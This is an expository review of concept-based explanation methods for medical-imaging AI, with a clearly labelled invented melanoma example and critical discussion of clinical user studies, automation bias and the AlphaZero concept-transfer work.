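A hospital can use both routes in five steps:

1. **Test the expert's list.** She writes it before she sees any discovered concepts, so that they can't influence her, and includes flaws she suspects. The analysts correct the significance level for the number of tests.
2. **Measure what the list leaves unexplained.** The analysts compute the completeness score of the listed concepts and collect the images on which predictions from the list differ from the network's own.
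3. **Run discovery.** The analysts keep the candidates that best account for those differences.
4. **Have experts name the candidates.** At least two experts do this separately, with examples from the whole range of activation strengths. They don't yet know how a candidate affects the prediction, because a feature that raises the score for cancer is more likely to remind them of a sign of cancer.
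5. **Test the named concepts on fresh data.** The images come from patients who played no part in the earlier steps. People label them for the concept itself, then change the concept in the image and record what the network does.

The fresh data matter because about 200 of 4,000 irrelevant features would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. The analysts would pick the most impressive of these, and a second test on the same images would repeat the coincidences. On new images, they only have to correct for the few concepts the experts named.

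The third step is still needed when the second gives a high completeness score. If a hospital tag appears mostly on scans that also show obvious disease, the listed signs may recover nearly all of the accuracy even though the network relies on the tag. The analysts should then look for candidates that change the network's predictions, even if they add little to the accuracy.

None of the studies described here tested the five steps together. Each step addresses an error that one of these studies found, but how often the whole procedure would catch a hidden flaw is unknown.

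### An invented example: a skin-lesion classifier

*The classifier in this example, its images and all the results are invented.*

A network labels photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or benign. It is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, because half of the lesions are melanomas. The team uses 2,000 photographs for the first four steps and keeps another 1,000 for the last. Every photograph comes from a different patient.

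A dermatologist lists six medical signs the network might use to judge skin lesions, and two image artifacts it might wrongly rely on, rulers and dark corners. She tests all eight, so each needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625 to count as significant. Five of the medical signs pass, and neither artifact does. If she stopped here, she would conclude that the network judges lesions much as she does.

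**Step 2.** Predictions from the five signs alone are right 76 per cent of the time, so completeness is (0.76 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.65. Five random directions reach only 0.20. The signs matter, but they don't account for about a third of the network's advantage over guessing. The network's predictions differ from those based on the signs on 400 photographs, and the network is right on 340 of these and the signs on 60.

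**Step 3.** The analysts train an SAE with 4,000 features on one layer and keep the 20 features that best predict the network's answers on those 400 photographs.

**Step 4.** Two dermatologists name the 20 features separately and agree on names for 12. Five of the 12 are versions of signs already on the list. The other seven are new and include skin-marker ink, blue-grey areas and hair. The team records the eight features without an agreed name as unexplained instead of discarding them.

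**Step 5.** The dermatologists label the 1,000 fresh photographs for the seven new concepts. An image editor then removes each concept wherever it appears, and the team counts how often the network's answer changes in each direction. If a concept had no consistent influence, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

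| Concept removed | Photographs | Melanoma to benign | Benign to melanoma | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 120 | 30 | 6 | 0.00007 |
| Blue-grey areas | 90 | 25 | 2 | 0.000006 |
| Hair | 140 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |

The other four concepts have p-values above 0.05. Correcting for seven tests lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007, so ink and blue-grey areas pass and hair doesn't. Hair would have passed without the correction. It may have a weak influence, but the team would need more photographs to find out.

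Editing a photograph could itself change the network's answer, so the team also retouches a patch of plain skin of the same size in each of the 120 photographs that contain ink. This changes five answers from melanoma to benign and four from benign to melanoma, which suggests that the ink caused most of the earlier changes.

Only people can say what the two findings mean. The dermatologist recognizes blue-grey areas as a sign of melanoma that she had forgotten to list. The ink is a spurious concept. It predicted melanoma in the training data because doctors at this hospital draw around suspicious lesions before removing them. Of the 30 photographs that the network switched to classifying as benign without the ink, 12 show melanomas. At a clinic where nobody marks the skin, the network would probably miss cancers like these.

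When the analysts add both concepts to the list, the accuracy of predictions made from the list alone rises from 76 to 84 per cent on the new photographs, and completeness rises to 0.85. Part of this improvement comes from the ink concept, so the explanation is more complete partly because it includes a flaw in the model.

The team decides to retrain the network on photographs without ink. They will need another fresh set to check the result, because they used these 1,000 to decide what to change.

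## How clinicians test their own concepts on a model

Kim and colleagues tested the retinal network with signs that doctors use for grading. For grade 4, the relevant signs had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score, as a doctor would expect. For grade 1, the network departed from doctors' rules. Microaneurysms, which are typical of grade 1, scored high, but so did a sign labelled HMA (described in the paper as aneurysms), which is more typical of grade 2.

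The network also often gave grade 2 to scans that should have been grade 1. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less importance at grade 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix such errors.

However, the scores don't fully explain this error. A high TCAV score at grade 1 means that more HMA raises the network's score for grade 1, which by itself would make grade 2 less likely. The error would make sense if HMA raised the grade 2 score even more, but TCAV records only the direction of each effect, not its size. The doctor's remedy could make things worse, because it would lower the grade 1 score of scans that the network already grades too high. It would be safer to remove HMA from the misgraded scans first and see whether the grade changes.

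The paper mentions only one doctor, who evaluated the test's results. It doesn't report that anyone acted on her suggestion or that the scores changed how she graded scans.

### Sliders for pathologists

Several of the same researchers at Google later let doctors work with CAVs directly. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) describe SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. A pathologist gives it an image of tissue, and it returns similar images from past patients along with their diagnoses. This can help pathologists assign a Gleason grade, which rates the likely severity of prostate cancer. Neighbouring grades can look alike, but the choice between them often determines the treatment.

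The researchers developed SMILY over several months with three pathologists, meeting them about every two weeks. The pathologists wanted to control which kinds of similarity counted. Inflammation, for example, might matter at one moment and be a distraction the next.

SMILY uses a general-purpose network that turns each image into 128 numbers, and it shows about 15 of the closest matches per page. Pathologists can refine a search by cropping the image to the part that matters, picking results they want more of, or moving sliders for medical concepts such as fused glands.

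To make the sliders, Cai and colleagues asked pathologists to list the concepts that matter for diagnosing prostate cancer. Two pathologists marked which of these concepts appeared in each of 100 images, and the researchers trained a CAV for each concept. CAVs trained on 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to those trained on all the labels, so more labels would have changed the directions little, but the similarity doesn't show that the directions were right.

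Moving a slider by an amount s shifts the search along the CAV v:

q′ = q + s × v

Here q is the activation of the pathologist's image, and SMILY searches for the images closest to q′ instead of q. Suppose q is (2, 1) and the CAV for fused glands is (0.6, 0.8). One past image is at (2.1, 0.9) and another, with more fused glands, is at (2.4, 1.6). The first is closer to q (0.14 away, compared with 0.72). Setting the slider to 0.5 puts q′ at (2.3, 1.4), which is 0.54 from the first image and 0.22 from the second, so the image with more fused glands now ranks higher.

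When people moved the slider for fused glands the other way, they expected separate glands, but SMILY sometimes returned tissue with no glands. Cai and colleagues fixed this with relative CAVs, which use images of the opposite concept as counterexamples.

### Whether the sliders find the right images

To check the tools, Cai and colleagues had pathologists rate from 1 to 7 how strongly the desired feature appeared in search results. The pathologists saw results with and without refinement side by side and didn't know which was which.

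| Tool | Rating with refinement | Rating without | Share of cases with a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping the image | 5.3 | 2.8 | 88% |
| Choosing example results | 4.6 | 2.8 | 82% |
| Moving a concept slider | 5.4 | 2.6 | 99% |

The sliders and the chosen examples were tested on the same 40 images, ten for each of four concepts: fused glands, tubular glands, the amount of supporting tissue (stroma) and overstaining with a dye. The sliders clearly did better. Choosing examples made the results worse in 7 per cent of cases, either because the first results included no good examples or because the chosen ones contained a mix of features.

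The raters looked only for the intended concept, so their ratings can't show whether a slider also adds other concepts. The researchers therefore showed the images to another pathologist without naming the concepts. The pathologist identified most of the concepts correctly and saw no others in those images. But for the fused-glands slider, the pathologist also listed three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands in real tissue.

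When pathologists later used SMILY for diagnosis, the same slider at its highest setting sometimes returned harmless stroma, because the small dots in that tissue look like extremely fused glands. This error is serious because the extent of gland fusion helps distinguish Gleason grade 3 from grade 4. Cai and colleagues suggest adding such lookalikes to the counterexamples when training the CAV.

### The study with 12 pathologists

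Twelve pathologists with 1 to 20 years of experience then used SMILY to assess prostate tissue. Each examined six images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. Two lay on the border between grades, two contained an irrelevant feature that was larger than the relevant one, and two showed a mixture of patterns. The participants used SMILY for three images and an ordinary search tool for the other three, which ranked past images by similarity but did not let them refine the search.

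| Rating from 1 to 7 | SMILY | Ordinary search | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.034 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| Trust: the tool is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Trust: the tool is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| Would continue using it | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". But Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy of their diagnoses (p = 0.55) or in how certain they felt about them (p = 0.7).

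The study included only 36 diagnoses with each tool, too few to rule out a real effect on accuracy in either direction. If pathologists get about 70 per cent of such cases right, chance alone could produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the tools. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

The ratings also apply to SMILY as a whole. Participants had all three refinement tools together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the concept sliders. The activity logs suggest that the sliders were at least quick to use, since a typical adjustment took 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for choosing examples. One pathologist kept picking examples that contained too much stroma and fixed this only by switching to a slider.

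### From searching to testing

Pathologists also used the tools to find out how the search algorithm worked. When SMILY returned something unexpected, they guessed which feature had caused it, removed that feature and searched again. One participant wanted to cut a second gland out of the image to test such a guess.

Participants also cropped images to work out whether they or the algorithm had made a mistake. One pathologist kept getting images of abnormal cells that can precede prostate cancer and began to doubt their own reading of the tissue. In such cases, participants cropped out whatever they thought had misled the search. If the unexpected images then disappear, the removed area probably caused them. But the pathologist could still be wrong, because that area might really contain abnormal cells they had overlooked. Cai and colleagues describe these tests from the participants' comments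 and behavior and don't report how often the participants' theories were correct.

Participants also used the sliders to test a diagnosis. Some who were deciding between grades 3 and 4 moved the fused-glands slider back and forth to see where their own case fitted among past cases. They found this helpful because the boundary between the grades is gradual. A slider could also remind them of something they hadn't considered, such as flattening of the space inside a gland.

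Some participants were reassured when more and more of the results matched the diagnosis they had in mind. But fused glands are a main criterion for grade 4, so moving the slider towards them should bring up more grade 4 cases whatever the patient's tissue looks like. A pathologist who already suspects grade 4 could mistake these results for evidence. One participant worried about this, and Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. They suggest that the software could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or highlight results that increasingly favour another diagnosis.

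SMILY's network finds similar images and doesn't make a diagnosis, so the pathologists were testing a search. For the retinal network, the equivalent would be a slider that shifts a scan's activation towards microaneurysms and shows the doctor how much that scan's grade changes.

### Concepts in hospital records

Many clinical concepts are not visible in a single image. An infection, for instance, may show up as a series of changes in a patient's measurements and drugs. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted TCAV to records of such changes. Its network processes the records of intensive-care patients hour by hour and predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours.

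Mincu and colleagues defined the concepts with clinical input and used rules to find examples. For kidney damage from drugs, they chose patients who had normal kidney function, received a type of anti-inflammatory drug that can harm the kidneys, and later developed a kidney injury. The counterexamples were patients who developed a kidney injury without taking such a drug. Since both groups had kidney injuries, the CAV couldn't simply represent the injury. They also matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay, time until the injury and deaths in hospital.

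To follow a concept over time, they measured whether the activation had moved towards it during the previous 24 hours:

presence = (aₜ − aₜ₋₂₄) · v ÷ ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₂₄‖

Here aₜ is the activation at hour t and v is the CAV. The result is 1 if the activation has moved exactly in the concept's direction and 0 if the change is unrelated to the concept. Because the formula measures change, it works best when a concept appears or gets worse, and it may miss an infection that has been stable for days. The researchers calculated the concept's effect on the prediction separately, with a directional derivative at each hour.

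They first tried this on artificial data with two concepts, each of which determined a different outcome. The method correctly found that each outcome depended only on its own concept. The results for the real records were less clear:

- **Kidney injury.** This concept raised the predicted risk, as it should, since it is almost the same thing the network predicts. The researchers included it as a check.
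- **Antibiotics.** They used these drugs as a sign of bacterial infection, a risk factor for kidney injury. The classifiers behind the CAVs were right only 61 to 65 per cent of the time, but the concept did influence the predictions.
- **Anti-inflammatory drugs.** The effect was small and unclear. Either the network hardly uses this information or the CAV doesn't represent it well.
- **Sex.** No classifier could detect it reliably. Mincu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the network ignores sex, because the examples or the time window may have been unsuitable.

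The researchers compared the concepts with two methods that rank individual entries in the records. The two methods' top 15 entries had little in common apart from blood tests for creatinine and urea nitrogen. Doctors use creatinine to diagnose kidney injury, so its high rank gives them nothing to act on. A concept such as dehydration or damage from a drug could suggest a treatment, but the study didn't test whether such explanations lead to better care.

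In the study by Mincu and colleagues, clinicians could not explore the network themselves, but they helped define the concepts, and one clinician assessed the concepts and results. The researchers still saw a risk of confirmation bias, because someone building a CAV might keep adjusting it until the expected concept appears. They compared several time windows and ways of training the classifier. Trying many versions of one CAV makes a false finding more likely, just as testing many concepts does. A doctor should therefore settle the definition before seeing any results, or count every version as a separate test.

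### Prostate scans read with and without the network

Radiologists already share a vocabulary for prostate scans, the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS). It lists the features to look for and rates each suspicious area from 1 to 5, where 3 means uncertain. In *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (2023), Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues built a network that finds and classifies these areas and gives PI-RADS features as the reasons for its classifications. Two radiologists annotated the images used to train it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a conference version of the system, whose interface shows radiologists a colour map over the scan and the PI-RADS features behind the prediction.

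Here the clinicians' concepts are fixed before training. Readers can compare the network's reasons with the scan, which is a narrower task than choosing a new concept and testing it. Experts confirmed 1,080 of the 1,352 explanations, or 80 per cent.

Hamm and colleagues then compared readings with and without the network's help. For areas rated 3, the confidence of non-expert readers rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5, and they finished 58 seconds faster. Both differences were statistically significant. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, also reports that these readers' accuracy rose by 18 per cent and their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, by 38 per cent. It doesn't report whether these gains were statistically significant or measured in percentage points.

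The better accuracy is encouraging, because readers most need help with these cases. But the readers received a prediction along with its explanation, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped. The scans used for training also came from a single manufacturer's machines, and an unusually large share of the patients had significant cancer, so the results may be worse at other hospitals.

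### What an explanation adds to a prediction

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare the same prediction with and without it. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* did this with nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages. On their own, they were wrong by 23.5 days on average. With the network's predictions, the error fell to 15.7 days, a significant improvement. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

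The study may have missed a small benefit. It compared its three stages with a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same 10 clinicians took part in every stage. A test that compared each clinician with their own earlier results would probably have been more sensitive.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study of brain scans that had a similar result. Jin and others (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade tumours in 25 patients. The surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the network's predictions and 88.5 per cent with saliency maps as well. The gain from adding saliency maps wasn't statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the changes that surgeons made after seeing an explanation were wrong.

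The brain study used heat maps as explanations, so its result may not hold for concepts. But the result does show why the improvement in the prostate study isn't good evidence that the PI-RADS explanations themselves helped.

### How strong the wider evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found 51, with a median of only 10 clinicians per study. Of these, 37 used heat maps or similar methods, and only six used concepts.

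They rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. These figures add up to 52, so they probably counted one study twice. They rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk, however well it was designed, including the prostate study, which had seven radiologists. A high rating can therefore mean only that a study was small, though small studies are a poor basis for conclusions about clinicians in general.

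The largest study of concept explanations, by Bashir and others (2025), involved 46 clinicians and ran at six hospitals. A network assessed ultrasound scans of fetal growth and explained its answers with anatomical landmarks and image quality. Ud Din and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as low. They report in one place that clinicians found explanations based on outlined anatomy useful in 72.4 per cent of cases, and in another that explanations based on landmarks and image quality were useful in 75 per cent. Both figures are good, but they measure the clinicians' opinion of the explanations and don't show that the explanations helped them assess the scans more accurately.

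Mertes and others (2022) ran the largest study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, who also consider it the most rigorous. The study compared heat maps with altered images that show what would change the network's answer, and its 118 participants understood and trusted the altered images more. The participants weren't medical experts, but Ud Din and colleagues include them in their total of 861 clinicians. About one in seven of those "clinicians" was therefore a lay person, and the study provides little evidence of how doctors would react.

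Research on explanations for ultrasound in general has the same weakness. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 of 387 studies reported evaluating their explanations rather than just presenting them.

### Trust, accuracy and automation bias

Ud Din and colleagues separated what clinicians said about explanations from what they did with them. Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, most reported improvements in trust and in diagnosis, but few did in safety:

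| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 |

Counting more trust as a positive result is questionable, because trust helps patients only when the network is right. When it is wrong, extra trust makes clinicians more likely to accept its output anyway, a tendency called automation bias. In a study with six clinicians, Gallée and others (2024) explained a network's predictions with scores for individual medical attributes and with typical examples. These explanations made the clinicians more confident in the network's correct predictions, but also in its incorrect ones.

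Six people are too few to show how common this is. Ud Din and colleagues discuss Gallée's study in their section on heat maps and then conclude that explanations based on concepts and examples support good judgement without making clinicians complacent. But the study's attribute scores are a type of concept explanation, so its result is evidence against that conclusion.

Average accuracy can hide automation bias. Suppose a retinal network grades 100 scans and gets 90 right. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 81 of the correct grades and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 86 of the correct grades and 8 of the wrong ones. If she replaces every wrong grade she rejects with the right one, and every correct grade she rejects with a wrong one, her accuracy rises from 87 to 88 per cent. But she catches only two of the network's ten mistakes instead of six. The explanations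 would still look successful in a study that reported only her confidence and overall accuracy.

Other studies in the review suggest that this danger is real. In a study by Bergomi and others (2025), 10 clinicians went along with a network's predictions 86 per cent of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure in one place as the rate for deliberately wrong predictions, and in another as the rate for predictions in general. Such a rate would be alarming for wrong predictions, but could be quite reasonable for predictions in general if most of them were right.

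More detailed explanations don't necessarily help clinicians. Rezaeian and others (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, and it didn't change the clinicians' trust. Rezazade Mehrizi and others (2023) studied 2,760 decisions that 92 radiologists made about breast X-rays. Heat maps didn't reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, even when combined with numerical attributes. Ud Din and colleagues left the X-ray study out of their main results because people had designed its explanations by hand. If anything, this makes its result more worrying, since the explanations didn't contain the errors of an automatic method.

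The two studies with positive safety results both required clinicians to weigh alternatives. In one, Cabitza and others showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and the clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In the other, they gave 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and made the clinicians' trust better match the network's reliability. Both studies were small, but concept tests could easily use the same idea. When a test shows a doctor that microaneurysms raised a scan's grade, it could also show which signs lowered the grade, along with past scans that had the same signs but a different grade.

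An eye hospital could test whether concept scores help its doctors by having them grade scans in three ways: alone, with the network's grade, and with both the grade and the concept scores. Each doctor should see different scans under each condition and in a random order, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of the concept scores. The scans must include some that the network grades incorrectly. The hospital should report separately how often doctors accept correct grades and how often they catch incorrect ones.

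## How experts judge concepts that the machine found

The pathologists who used SMILY's sliders had chosen the concepts themselves. When an algorithm finds the concepts, experts have to recognize something they didn't ask for and decide whether it is relevant to the diagnosis. If nobody has described it before, they also have to learn it.

### Five gastroenterologists and five kinds of explanation

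*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) explains a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal ones and abnormal ones, which show polyps, inflammation or other signs of disease. The network correctly classified 95.3 per cent of its test images and 88 of 100 images from two other collections.

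The researchers showed gastroenterologists five kinds of explanation. One was a GradCAM heat map, which marks the regions that mattered most for a prediction. Another was a plot of TCAV scores for the concepts "polyp" and "instrument". The other three used concept relevance propagation (CRP), which assumes that each channel of a layer represents one concept.

CRP divides the class score among the channels according to what each contributed. Each channel's share is its relevance, which is negative if the channel lowered the score. Suppose the score is 6. One channel has an activation of 2 and a weight of 2, and another has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, so their relevances are 4 and 2. To make a heat map for the first channel's concept alone, CRP follows only that channel's 4 back towards the pixels, dividing it in the same way at every layer. If one pixel supplied three quarters of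 the channel's activation and another pixel the rest, they receive 3 and 1.

People had chosen "polyp" and "instrument" beforehand, and the researchers used CAVs to find channels that responded to them, so the CRP heat maps showed familiar concepts. The concepts that the machine found appeared in the last two kinds of explanation. A prototype map groups images for which the same channels mattered and shows a typical image, or prototype, from each group. A prototype-concept matrix lists how relevant each channel is to each prototype.

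Five gastroenterologists, all experienced and familiar with machine learning, answered nine questions about these explanations. Their overall impressions were:

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heat maps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| CRP heat maps | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Prototype maps | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Prototype-concept matrices | 4 | 0 | 1 |

One of the four positive answers for the maps and matrices applied only to model development. Storås and colleagues conclude that doctors found both hard to interpret and didn't prefer them for clinical use. That conclusion is odd, because these were the two best-rated explanations and one doctor chose the matrices as a favourite. The other doctors' choices were GradCAM; GradCAM or CRP, depending on the purpose; a combination of three methods; and no explanation.

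Several doctors said the extra information in the CRP heat maps could be a barrier in the clinic, where explanations have to be quick to read. Another worry was that a doctor might lose trust in a correct prediction if the heat map highlights a different area from the one the doctor would look at, which is the reverse of automation bias.

The doctors largely agreed on what the prototypes represented and recognized most of them as medical findings, conditions or parts of the anatomy. They also noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed a separate group. One doctor pointed out that software often mistakes one polyp for several when its appearance changes during a procedure, and the separate group suggests that this network has the same weakness. That comment is more useful than a rating because a developer could act on it.

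Five doctors are too few to rank the methods by their ratings. If three of the five like GradCAM, the share among all gastroenterologists could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. The doctors also gave only opinions and made no diagnoses.

### When two methods disagree about an instrument

The CRP heat maps indicated that instruments made the network more likely to classify an image as normal, although an instrument in the picture isn't a sign of health. TCAV found no significant effect. To test whether instruments had this effect, Storås and colleagues cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3 to 78.3 per cent, so the network missed almost four times as many. Accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9 to 96.7 per cent.

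Both changes are towards "normal", as CRP had suggested. But a pasted tube might also hide the polyp that made an image abnormal. Pasting in healthy tissue instead would show how much of the drop came from hiding polyps. The retouched skin in the melanoma example was a similar control.

Storås and colleagues suspect that TCAV missed the effect because the CAV pointed in the wrong direction, the problem that Pahde and colleagues described. The size of the change may also matter, since TCAV measures the response to a tiny step and pasting in a tube is a large one. CRP, for its part, can't represent a concept that the network spreads over many channels. For bright white instruments, the most relevant channels didn't represent instruments.

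### Changing one attribute at a time

A generative network can redraw an image with one attribute changed, so unlike a heat map, it can show which property of a region matters. Experts then only have to describe the change.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) did this for eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Its generator, StylEx, turns an image into several thousand numbers and rebuilds it from them. StylEx is trained to make the rebuilt image look realistic, resemble the original and get nearly the same prediction from the classifier. It therefore has to keep details that affect the classifier's prediction, even if people would barely notice them.

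The software then looks for numbers that affect the prediction. StylEx had 5,952 numbers in total, and the researchers discarded the first 2,048 because changing these often made the images unrealistic. They raised and lowered each of the remaining 3,904 by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and counted how often the predicted probability moved by more than 0.15. A number qualified as an attribute if this happened in roughly 10 per cent of the images in both classes, or 20 per cent in one, and the effect had a consistent direction. The researchers adjusted the cut-off by hand to leave about 10 attributes per classifier.

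A panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine-learning engineers watched animations in which one attribute grew and shrank in five example images. A clinician first described the change, and the others then proposed reasons why it might help the classifier. These are some of their conclusions:

| Prediction | What raised it | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
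| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Less visible blood vessels on the white of the eye | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably a stand-in for sex |
| High blood sugar | Paler edges of the eyelids | Possibly new, perhaps linked to gland disease |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings, perhaps due to the dataset |

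The panel compared the signs with the medical literature to separate known ones from possible discoveries. The researchers had also trained most of the classifiers to predict age and sex, so that they could find signs that were proxies for other properties. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the network had probably learned to infer it partly from make-up.

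Other cases depended on knowing where the images came from. One attribute was the thickness of the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that is more common in older people. The clinicians first saw it without knowing whether it raised or lowered the predicted blood sugar. They expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction, because diabetes control tends to worsen with age, but a thicker ring lowered it. Colleagues who knew the dataset then suggested that the screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are healthier. Plots of the data supported this explanation, but the clinicians had explained the opposite result just as easily.

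The paper is inconsistent about what the network had learned from chest X-rays. According to the results section, darker, overexposed images raised the prediction of "abnormal", but according to the abstract and discussion, underexposed images did. The panel's explanation was that portable machines vary more in exposure and sicker patients are more often X-rayed with them, which would fit either version.

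### How far to trust the panel

The panel had a broad range of skills but few doctors. One ophthalmologist interpreted all the eye images, and one radiologist interpreted all the X-rays. Two of the researchers who developed the models also sat on the panel. In each field, one expert chose beforehand which attributes the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change in the images seemed physiologically plausible. This saves time, but it could remove an artifact or a real discovery before anyone else sees it. Some attributes changed the images in ways that the experts could see but not explain.

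The link between paler eyelids and high blood sugar is still only a hypothesis. The classifier for blood sugar was a weak predictor, with an area under the curve of 0.70, although Lang and colleagues say they aimed for about 0.8 or more. To establish the link, researchers would have to measure eyelid colour directly in new patients, rule out age, make-up and lighting as explanations, and repeat the result at another clinic. Lang and colleagues warn against using eyelid colour alone for screening.

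*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method in dermatology, on classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered photographs of lesions to change the prediction, and physicians described the differences in medical terms. The study audited five prominent dermatology systems, so developers could use the approach on a product they hadn't built. Skin photographs are hard for generators, however. Lang and colleagues report that the type they used can perform poorly when backgrounds, lighting and camera angles vary.

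A generator also has to be tied to the classifier. In *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging* (Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed, 2023), the generator learned from 200,000 images from swallowed camera capsules and produced 512 candidate concepts. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience looked at images for the candidates and identified some as inflammation (mild and severe), changes in blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. Other candidates represented anatomy, debris or the type of camera.

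When a separate classifier labels an image abnormal, the software explains the prediction with whichever of these medical concepts is closest to the image, without examining the inside of the classifier. The explanation can therefore describe the image correctly but be wrong about why the classifier labeled it abnormal. If the classifier had reacted to the type of camera, for example, the software would still give "ulcer" as the explanation for an image with an ulcer, because the researchers had left the camera concepts off the list.

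Newer tools use diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses one to turn healthy retinal scans into diseased ones by adding lesions, while preserving the vessels and the optic disc so that the eye still looks like the same patient's. Experts found the images realistic, which makes them a fairer test than masked images. But a realistic lesion could reflect what the generator learned about disease rather than what the classifier uses. The doctor with the retinal network should therefore use real scans to confirm what she sees in generated ones.

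*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* extends the idea to cancer tissue. It warns that heat maps can lead people to overestimate a model through confirmation bias. The corneal ring suggests that generated images carry the same risk. Experts could reduce this risk if, before seeing the answer, they wrote down which way they expect an attribute to move the prediction.

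### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

Chess is an easier field than medicine for studying whether an unfamiliar concept is worth learning, because strong programs can judge a move at once, while in medicine it can take years to find out. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

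AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network's judgement with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference, so they look for a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activation in a worse one. Among the directions that satisfy all these conditions, they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, they reverse the inequality.

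A vector of zeros satisfies every condition in the formula as printed and is the smallest solution, so the actual calculation presumably requires a minimum difference between the lines. Suppose that minimum is 1, and the preferred line has activations (3, 1) and (4, 2) while the worse line has (1, 2) and (2, 2). The second step requires 2v₁ ≥ 1, so v₁ must be at least 0.5. The vector (0.5, 0) also meets the condition for the first step, so it is the smallest solution. The concept then depends only on the first neuron.

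The researchers first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled, and it recovered some more reliably than others. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports how often the conditions held in positions the method hadn't used. In one layer they held 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

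### How the researchers chose what to teach

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. On positions illustrating the concept, this student chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Testing whether the concepts could be learned removed 97.6 per cent of them.

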